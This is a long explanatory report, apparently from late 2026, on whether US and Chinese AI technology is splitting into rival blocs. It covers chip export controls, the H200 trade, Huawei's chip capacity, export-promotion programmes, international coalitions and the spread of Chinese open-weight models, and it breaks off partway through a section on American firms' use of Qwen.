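# Will the world split into separate US and Chinese AI technology blocs?

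## What would an AI bloc be, and what have Washington and Beijing done to build one?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and each government now promotes its own companies' AI technology to other countries. Some analysts expect this to divide the world into two AI blocs, each a group of countries that uses one side's technology and is largely closed to the other's. That would go further than decoupling, in which two economies cut the trade, investment, research and technical links between them, by law or by choice. The United States and China could decouple and have separate AI technology without creating blocs, if other countries, such as Brazil and Indonesia, kept buying from both.

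### The AI stack and three tests for a split

Engineers call the layers of technology behind an AI service its "stack". Suppose a hospital in Nairobi runs a chatbot for patients awaiting surgery, and one of them asks whether to take her blood pressure tablet in the morning. The hospital's application looks up her notes and sends them with her question to a model, perhaps OpenAI's GPT or Alibaba's Qwen, which writes the reply. The model runs on specialised data-centre chips, which the hospital might own but more probably rents through a cloud company. Standards connect the layers. A common format for medical records lets the application read the notes, and a common way of sending requests to models lets the hospital switch models without rewriting its software.

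Some layers are much easier to control than others. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips in California, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can make. Each of these steps is a chokepoint, meaning that so few firms can do it that their governments can cut others off. Models are harder to withhold. Many versions of Qwen are open-weight, which means anyone can download the trained parameters and run them on their own machines. The hospital could run one of these versions on American chips without anyone in Beijing being able to switch it off.

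Three tests help show how far a split has gone. The supply test is whether goods and services still cross between the two sides, such as whether a Chinese company can buy Nvidia's chips. The mixing test is whether a user can combine parts from both, as the hospital would by running Qwen on Nvidia hardware. The exclusivity test, the hardest of the three, is whether taking one side's technology means giving up the other's. For example, Washington might let the hospital's cloud company have American chips only if it removed its Huawei equipment.

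The United States and China could stop supplying each other altogether without any third country having to choose between them. Blocs would exist only if countries had to use one side's technology exclusively, or if mixing the two were so difficult that a choice in one layer settled the rest.

### Weaponized interdependence

The most influential account of why governments interfere with these supply chains is *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. It starts from the shape of networks. A newcomer gains most by connecting where others already connect, so a few hubs come to carry most of the traffic. Each hub is subject to the laws of the country it is in. If that country's government has agencies with the legal power and skill to command the firms at the hub, it can watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon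 effect. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

Their main financial example was SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative whose messaging system banks use to instruct each other to move money. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury gained access to SWIFT's records and used them to trace terrorist financing. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

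A government that cuts off one user of a network shows the others that their access is conditional too. This gives them a reason to build a rival system as insurance, even if the existing hub is cheaper and works better. Russia and China each launched a payment messaging system within a few years of Iran's disconnection. Such substitutes take years to build and may never match the original, so using the chokepoint can still be rational, but each use gives others a reason to depend on it less. *The Cloud Can Solve America's AI Problems* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, raised this concern about American chip restrictions, warning that broad bans could damage US firms' market dominance and, with it, the government's leverage over AI.

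In *The Weaponized World Economy*, a 2025 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Farrell and Newman treated the American controls on AI chips as another use of the technique. They argued that China had learned to use it too, through its hold on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many electronics.

The two scholars' *Chained to Globalization* (2020) argued that it was too late for the US and Chinese economies to decouple, because production runs through too many firms and countries for a government to pull out without enormous disruption. In *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"* (2022), Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment described a partial separation already under way and thought Washington more likely to cut too many ties than too few. On this view, the most likely result is friction and costly duplication, while a good deal of trade continues.

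The forecast of two camps goes back to 2018, when Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, told a private audience in San Francisco that the most likely future was a Chinese-led internet and a non-Chinese internet led by America. In its 2021 final report, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which he chaired, presented AI as a contest with China that the United States had to win and was not prepared for. By late 2025 Schmidt was worried that most governments would settle on Chinese models because they are free. That would be a less clear split, since most of those models could still be running on American chips.

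### From chip controls to export promotion

The United States began by trying to deny China the hardware for advanced AI. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed export controls on advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment going to China. Export controls are rules that forbid a sale abroad or require a government licence for it. These applied to any buyer in China, even for harmless commercial uses, and as CNAS noted, they also covered chips made elsewhere with American technology, software or equipment. That last provision gave Washington a say over what factories in Taiwan and South Korea could sell to China, a nearly pure example of the chokepoint effect.

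Washington has been inconsistent in restricting chip sales to China. In 2026 it licensed sales of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, to approved Chinese buyers, then tightened its chip rules again in November. An analysis in Lawfare contrasts this record with the Cold War, when controls on sales to the Soviet Union and China were broad and companies could do almost nothing to roll them back. One reason was that the leading technology firms depended on federal money, which made up 65 percent of American research and development spending in 1960. Today's leading firms don't depend on it. According to Lawfare, the periods of looser controls let China lawfully stockpile equipment and rent advanced chips over the internet.

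The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued a week before it left office in January 2025, extended the controls from China to most of the world. It sorted countries into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 close allies, among them Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could import advanced chips with few limits.
- More than 100 countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the Gulf states, faced a cap of about 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027. Companies that met American security standards could exceed it.
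- China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes stayed shut out.

Large American and allied cloud companies could get general permission to build in middle-tier countries if they kept at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in the top tier and put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that tier.

If the rule had lasted, it would have grouped countries roughly as a bloc would, with a privileged core and an excluded rival. But it limited how many American chips the countries in between could buy without requiring them to give up Chinese ones. Microsoft and other companies objected that the limits would send these customers to China. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The same day, the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American export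 controls, which was closer to a demand that countries give up Chinese chips.

President Trump's Executive Order 14320, of July 23, 2025, took the different approach of trying to fill foreign markets with American technology before China could. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an export program, and Commerce launched it on the 90th day, according to Abrams in *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, a summary by another law firm, Baker Botts, gives the stated goal as American leadership in AI and less international dependence on the AI of foreign adversaries. In the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios spoke of making America the "indispensable engine" of secure AI for its partners, which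 in Farrell and Newman's terms means keeping the country as the hub.

### How the American AI Exports Program works

Companies apply in consortia, and each consortium must offer a "full-stack" package. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out five layers: hardware together with cloud services, data pipelines, models, cybersecurity, and applications for fields such as healthcare. A consortium could offer the Nairobi hospital everything from the chips to the chat application. It can apply without having a buyer. Commerce keeps a list of approved packages, which American officials present to foreign governments and companies.

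The conditions on suppliers differ by layer. Commerce presumes that a package meets its test for American hardware if at least 51 percent of the hardware's value is US content. A model's owner must normally be at least 51 percent American. An American company can meet that requirement for an open-weight model by deploying and supporting the model, unless its developer comes from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. Companies from such countries also cannot be members, subcontractors or local partners. In exceptional cases, a foreign firm can supply the main hardware or the model as a "National Champion Enterprise", but only in a package for its own country. This gives a government that favours a domestic model a way to use it within an American package.

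On the mixing test, a package is closed to Chinese models and almost closed to Chinese suppliers. These conditions restrict who may sell, but they do not require the buyer to use the package exclusively. The hospital could take the American package and still run a Chinese model on a separate server. To prevent this, Washington would have to use some other tool, such as the terms of a chip licence.

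A chosen consortium can get introductions to foreign officials, priority review of export licences and referrals to federal lenders when US officials judge that such help is in the American interest. The Commerce Department doesn't guarantee any of this help, or that the consortium will get a licence or find a customer.

The rollout was slow, and Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described delays and some confusion by March. The department accepted applications from April 1 to June 30 and received 78, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). It had intended to decide within 60 days of finding an application complete, but did not name the first 33 consortia until November 16. By then the program was officially called the American SI Exports Program, for "Super Intelligence", the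 government's new term for AI. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026) counted 19 companies leading the 33 consortia, since several lead more than one. Salesforce's package, for example, combines its cloud architecture, data management from Informatica, and AI agents that run on its own and other firms' models, according to Stan's *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026).

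A second route opened on November 30 for groups that form around a single foreign deal and supply only the layers it requires. This is a sensible response to how customers buy, but it weakens the idea of a bloc because a country can now get official American support for one layer and buy the others elsewhere.

Critics doubt that the program changes much. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, an article on the law and policy site Just Security, warned that it could become a way of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway, and urged the administration to treat it as economic statecraft. The rules lend some support to this concern, because Commerce considers a proposal stronger if American help could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology, but does not require this. Companies were also already courting governments.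 OpenAI had started its OpenAI for Countries scheme two months before the executive order. The first 33 names cannot settle the argument, because being selected does not mean having a contract. Settling it would take evidence that governments leaning towards Chinese suppliers had changed their minds.

### Pax Silica

Alongside the program that sells finished AI systems, the State Department runs Pax Silica, a coalition focused on the inputs to those systems. It covers critical minerals, energy, chips, advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, and 35 countries had signed a separate, looser AI Opportunity Statement.

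The founders of Pax Silica were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. India, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, the Philippines and Kazakhstan have since joined, as have seven European countries (Germany, Italy, Greece, Portugal, Sweden, Finland and Norway) and six Latin American ones (Argentina, Chile, Paraguay, Panama, Costa Rica and El Salvador). The Netherlands also takes part, at first as a partner that did not sign. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the signature of the EU as a whole in June. France has stayed out. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, emphasized French complaints that the initiative would "colonize Europe".

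Members of Pax Silica have promised rather little. MDDI (2025), Singapore's digital ministry, called the declaration non-binding when it signed, and the European Commission has taken the same view. Jacob Helberg, the American official behind the initiative, presents it as a defence against other countries' leverage. "We say no to weaponised dependency," he said in a speech when India joined (NewKerala, *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Declaration, Rejects "Weaponised Dependency"*). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that other observers saw a club whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Both views can be right, because countries that combine to escape China's hold on minerals also pool their own hold on chips.

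A State Department plan from August 2026 may come to matter more than the declaration. The department plans to spend up to $50 million on a platform that would certify where AI goods come from and speed their passage between members. The plan is so far limited to a pilot in one country. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reported that it would start with Panama's ports and customs authorities. If certified goods cleared customs faster, manufacturers would have a commercial reason to keep Chinese parts out, even without a government order.

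### China's self-reliance and its bid to lead

Chinese leaders made technological self-reliance a national goal before the American chip controls. In October 2020 the Communist Party's Central Committee called it a strategic support for the country's development. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should master high-end chips and basic software, and build an AI hardware and software system under its own control. If China succeeded, it would not need any part of the American stack.

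At the same time, Beijing opposes decoupling. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative objected to exclusive groups and to disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises the official Chinese view that American controls are an attempt to keep technological hegemony by fragmenting supply chains. The two positions are compatible, because China wants both to be safe from being cut off and to keep foreign markets open to its companies. It is less consistent about openness when it holds the advantage. It has restricted rare earth exports, and in October 2026 it drafted export controls on AI technology.

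China presented its alternative to the American coalition in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organisation and the government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan's 13 points include shared digital infrastructure, open-source cooperation, help for developing countries and international technical standards, with the United Nations as the main forum. Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) lists two further plans from the July 2026 conference, one on cooperation and development and one on ethical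 governance.

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement for the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on July 16, 2026. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi called it an answer to "the call of the Global South". The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended, although the body is outside the UN system. Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) describes it as a sign of Beijing's ambition to lead on global AI standards and infrastructure.

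So far the organisation exists mostly on paper. It has 38 founding members, and in November China became the first to ratify the agreement. A foreign ministry spokesman then said that Beijing would keep working to get the organisation running, 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported for Xinhua in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. The agreement provides for a council to take decisions and a secretariat to carry them out. The organisation's planned tasks include training for developing countries and a platform to match AI suppliers with countries that want AI. The platform is the nearest Chinese counterpart to the American menu. SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards policy, left open in its note *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* whether members would keep real choice or end up adopting Chinese-led standards.

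The membership lists look like two camps. WAICO's members include Russia, Iran, Pakistan, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, South Africa and Kenya, and of the 37 countries on SESEC's August 2026 list, only Kazakhstan had also joined Pax Silica. But Kazakhstan joined both within about three weeks, so neither side can have demanded exclusivity. Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, was also invited to WAICO and was still considering the invitation in September. CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026) reported that ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, had taken no position on either body.

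## Are chips and computing power separating, and should the US cut China off?

Kazakhstan could join both sides' organisations because membership committed it to little. Chips are a better guide to how far the two sides have separated, because they are physical goods from a handful of companies and either government can stop them at a border. In 2026 both governments limited trade in Nvidia's H200 chip. The US began to license sales to China, and China held back most of the imports.

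### The H200 trade

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 and a comparable AMD chip to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. On January 15, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, published the rule that put this into effect, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such sales, but now it would judge each application separately. The seller had to show that American customers would not wait longer for their orders, and it could send China no more than half as many of the chips as it had shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from every shipment.

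The testing sent the chips on a detour. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so each one bound for China had to enter the United States first, and there Washington collected its 25 percent as an import tariff. (The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.)

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carried Reuters' reporting. But in mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips and was holding back imports. In August it began granting import licences case by case, and ByteDance and Tencent took the first deliveries. Each company's American licence allowed it up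 to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

Hong Kong was one of the few places that suited both governments. It lies outside the mainland, but American export law treats it as part of China, so a licence for China can cover it. It was little use to the buyers, though. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* pointed out that the city cannot power that many chips. Reuters reported that by November around 600,000 H200s were in storage there, while several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

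On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, in the quarter to October 25. She said it was no longer shipping them but gave no reason. The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips, because it would mean a price of $4,000 each, a fraction of what an H200 sells for. Nvidia may have booked most of those sales in another quarter or not yet booked them, or Reuters' sources may have overestimated the stock. At the end of November the company was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026), and by early December it had announced no new shipments.

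By the supply test, the legal trade in AI chips has nearly stopped. American controls are only part of the reason. Washington still bans sales of Nvidia's better Blackwell chips, but from January it was willing to allow sales of a weaker chip that Chinese companies wanted, and Beijing kept most of those chips out.

### Can China supply itself?

Beijing's refusal will benefit China only if Chinese suppliers can eventually fill the gap. The leading supplier is Huawei, which makes the Ascend chips. According to the roadmap Huawei presented in September 2025, the Ascend 950 performs about a thousand trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a common format in AI work. Nvidia's H200 does about twice that. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 of the older Ascend 910C, against 72 chips in a comparable Nvidia Blackwell rack. The research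 firm SemiAnalysis calculated in April 2025 that Huawei's system had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's and used about four times the electricity. China can accept the higher consumption because it has plenty of electricity.

It is harder for Huawei to get enough chips. Factories make chips by projecting patterns of light onto silicon, and shorter wavelengths can draw finer lines. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell one to China, so SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses older machines with 193-nanometre light. It gets fine lines by exposing the same layer several times with slightly shifted patterns. Each pass adds cost and another chance of misalignment, so fewer of the chips work. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype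 EUV machine, but it had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for doing so was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

For a while Huawei avoided the problem by ordering from TSMC through an intermediary. The Washington think tank CSIS estimated in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million Ascend dies this way, and each 910C chip uses two. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C in 2026. Roughly the same number of H200s, a better chip, are in storage in Hong Kong.

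China is also short of memory. An AI chip spends much of its time waiting for data, so manufacturers mount stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the world's supply, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. The United States barred exports of HBM to China in December 2024. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), SemiAnalysis estimated that China's main memory maker, CXMT, could produce about two million stacks in 2026, which would be enough for about 250,000 of Huawei's 910C chips at eight stacks each. Huawei has since announced its own memory design for the 950, but it still needs a factory that can make that memory in volume.

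Huawei also has to win over programmers. Nvidia has been building CUDA, the software that lets developers program its chips, for about twenty years, and most AI code is written for it. A team that switches to CANN, Huawei's equivalent, has to rewrite and retest the code that most affects speed. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia for training while using Ascend to run the finished model. Training is harder because thousands of chips must stay synchronized for weeks, whereas a finished model can run on separate machines that serve different users.

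Huawei has made real progress on the easier job. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. DeepSeek also published the code, which matters as much as the traffic because other companies can now reuse its work.

Chinese chips still supply little computing power compared with American ones. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Epoch AI attributed the gap to Huawei's much smaller chip output and the lower energy efficiency of its best chips. Two sites cannot represent two countries,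 but a forecast of total chip output also shows a large gap. In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations forecast that Huawei's output would amount to about 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, with the share falling because Nvidia was growing faster. China can run many AI services on its own chips, but it cannot yet replace the computing power it would lose in a full cut-off.

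### What the allies hold

Most of the barriers in Huawei's way belong to American allies and partners, which also do a lot of business in China.

| | What it holds | What it could lose in China |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's EUV machines, and most of the older lithography machines that SMIC uses | More than a third of ASML's sales in 2024 |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron's machines for coating silicon, and most of the light-sensitive chemicals for lithography | About 40 percent of Tokyo Electron's sales in the year to March 2025, and supplies of rare earths |
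| South Korea | Most of the world's HBM | Large memory factories that Samsung and SK Hynix own there |
| Taiwan | TSMC's manufacturing and packaging of Nvidia's chips | TSMC's Chinese factories and customers, and possibly Taiwan's security, since Beijing claims the island |

Each allied government has followed Washington part of the way. The Netherlands and Japan began to require licences for more advanced chip-making equipment in 2023, but ASML has kept selling China some of the older machines that SMIC uses for its repeated exposures. The South Korean companies need American permission to send new equipment to their factories in China, and Chinese permission to keep running them. Washington can restrict some of these firms because it claims jurisdiction over goods made with American technology, but under tighter export controls the allies would still lose more lithography and HBM trade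 than the United States would.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it. It can sign a contract with a data centre in Malaysia, send its code and data over the internet, and get back a trained model. BIS already required a licence to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going, but Chinese companies could get round this by renting from a non-Chinese owner. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor.

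On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department filed a rule to restrict remote access to advanced chips, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days earlier, while Congress was asking how Nvidia's chips had reached China. The board reinstated him on November 23. Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

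The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any overseas data centre that will give Chinese companies, or companies from other countries under US arms embargoes, a "significant" amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The requirement also covers chips already abroad if their owner later starts serving such customers. Data centres that were already serving them before the rule took effect on November 19 have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

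Exporters now also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that the chips will be passed on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt as long as suppliers report the shipments. The exemption gives companies such as Microsoft and Amazon an advantage over local operators. The same rule formally abolished the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, though its list of five countries revives the earlier rule's idea of a middle tier for a much smaller group.

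A good deal remains open:

- BIS will review applications case by case, with no presumption of refusal, so the same text could produce a near-ban or a steady flow of licences.
- A Chinese company could rent smaller amounts from many unconnected data centres. That would be a poor way to train a large model but a workable way to run one.
- Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt. The same chips can rank videos one day and train a chatbot the next, so enforcement depends on operators knowing what their customers are doing.
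- Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rental arrangements "contestable".
- The rule works through exports, and a chip that stays in an American data centre is never exported.

On the exclusivity test, the rule comes closer to forcing a choice than anything in the American export program, but the choice is between customers. A data centre in Johor can still install Huawei equipment, but it may lose the right to buy Nvidia chips and rent them in bulk to Alibaba. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) described the risk to Malaysian projects that had counted on Chinese demand.

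### The case for and against cutting China off

Huang has made the best-known case against controls. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they hand China's market and developers to a rival stack. Developers write for the chips they can get. If Chinese developers write for Ascend, their models will run well on it, and foreign users of those models will have a reason to buy Huawei's hardware. DeepSeek's published code is an early example.

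One reply is that Beijing had already chosen this course. Self-reliance was its goal before the October 2022 controls, and it kept out most of the H200s even when Washington was willing to sell them. Huang's supporters can answer that the controls made self-reliance urgent, as Farrell and Newman's account of weaponized interdependence would predict. Both points are probably true, so lifting the controls now would win back much less of the market than Nvidia lost.

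Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues the opposite. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he wrote that access to chips would largely decide whether China could match the United States in AI. He argued that more efficient training does not remove the need for chips, because companies spend the savings on training better models. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies use its control of the supply chain to gain a lead, then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. At Davos in January 2026, he compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Both men have a commercial interest, since Nvidia wants to sell in China and Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories.

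There is good evidence that chips hold Chinese companies back. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model attributed gaps in the model's knowledge to less training computation. The chip shortage is also why Chinese companies rent computing power in Johor and why some buyers pay smugglers. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, who had long denied that smuggling was happening, conceded to a Senate committee on December 3 that computers with Nvidia chips were reaching China illegally. He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the controls.

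Two facts count against Amodei's argument. Chinese laboratories release models only months behind the best American ones, despite having far less computing power. The Chinese government, which knows its companies' needs, was also prepared to leave 600,000 good chips in storage. It evidently thinks a stronger Huawei later is worth a shortage now.

The evidence supports controls on chip-making equipment and memory more clearly than controls on finished chips. An embargo on the H200 slows Chinese laboratories but also sends customers to Huawei. An EUV machine would help Huawei make more and better chips, and Beijing would be unlikely to leave it unused. Rental is harder to judge because it gave Chinese laboratories the computing power that Amodei wants to deny them, but also kept their developers on CUDA, using hardware that Washington could later cut off. The November rule gives up some of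 that leverage to tighten the shortage of computing power.

### Does a lead make AI safer?

Some researchers who worry about losing control of advanced AI support chip controls because a lead could allow more time for caution. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of one or two years, unlike one of a month or two, could let a country slow down at a dangerous moment. Amodei, who did early research on AI safety, takes a similar view.

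Others think the race leaves less time to make AI safe, when it is meant to provide more. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, replied to Amodei in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that nobody knows how to control an AI much more capable than people, so whoever builds one first loses too. He wanted each country to adopt binding safety standards in its own interest. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argued that if superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming military power, a race towards it also gives the rival a reason to attack first. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want an international ban on building superintelligence.

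*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between teams to build AI. Each team has a skill level, *c*, and chooses a level of caution, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI is safe with probability *s*. A team that is well ahead can therefore be careful and still win, which is Aschenbrenner's point. But the risk can rise with more teams, more hostility between them, or better information about how close the rivals are. The model also treats the leader's skill as given, whereas in practice a government that wants a lead has to race for it. Much then depends on whether the leader would really pause and use its lead to be careful, and that lead is small because Chinese models are only months behind.

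Supporters of a treaty to limit AI training also have reason to care where chips are made, because the treaty would need some way to count them. This is easier while TSMC makes nearly all of them. If Huawei built a complete supply chain inside China, inspectors would need Beijing's cooperation to count the chips made there.

The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI, but neither has announced a limit on training or a way to check one. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's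 account called for AI to stay under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

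## Are models, research and technical standards separating?

Chinese AI companies are short of chips, but several of them give away their models as open weights, including Alibaba with Qwen, Moonshot AI with Kimi, and DeepSeek. American companies run these models on servers in the United States, so US and Chinese technology mix far more in models than in chips.

Closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, have separated further. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer theirs in China, and the Chinese government requires companies to register a model with regulators before offering it to the public there.

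### How widely people use Chinese models

Most developers get open models from the website Hugging Face. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models there from November 2023. Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026 they had been downloaded 1.15 billion times, against 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Chinese models were also the basis for 70 percent of new derivatives, which are models made by training an existing one further. Nearly all of those started from Qwen.

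Downloads are a rough guide to use. Lambert and Brand counted every request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches the same small model each night adds 30 downloads a month, while a company that copies a model once and serves millions of customers adds one. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three-quarters of downloads, and Qwen comes in many small sizes. Among large models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super did exceptionally well for their size, while DeepSeek V3.2 did poorly.

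Company figures are even harder to interpret. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its models had more than 3 billion downloads in the six months to August, over three times the total Lambert and Brand counted for Qwen through March. Some of the difference is growth, but Alibaba probably also counts more broadly. Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share of a year's downloads at 41 percent, but its figures are not limited to language models.

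OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, records how much text each one processes. Among the ten open models with the most traffic each month, the Chinese share rose from under 3 percent to over 70 percent in 14 months. This is better evidence of use, but these developers can easily switch models, and a bank or hospital may behave differently.

The free models are not far behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long each open model took to match a score that a publicly available closed model had already reached on an index of benchmarks. On December 3, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI used a different index and found an average gap of four months since January. *How far behind are open models?*,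 a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months where the test questions were public and eight to ten months where they were private. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not.

Moonshot's experience suggests why a company would give such a model away. It launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because it had run out of computing power, but it still planned to publish the weights within days. Krywko (2026) explained in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that other organisations could then run K3 on their own machines, so it would reach many more users than Moonshot's chips could serve.

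### What a user comes to depend on

The best evidence on American use of Chinese models comes from an investigation by two House committees, which questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant for guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb has no contract with Alibaba and pays it nothing.

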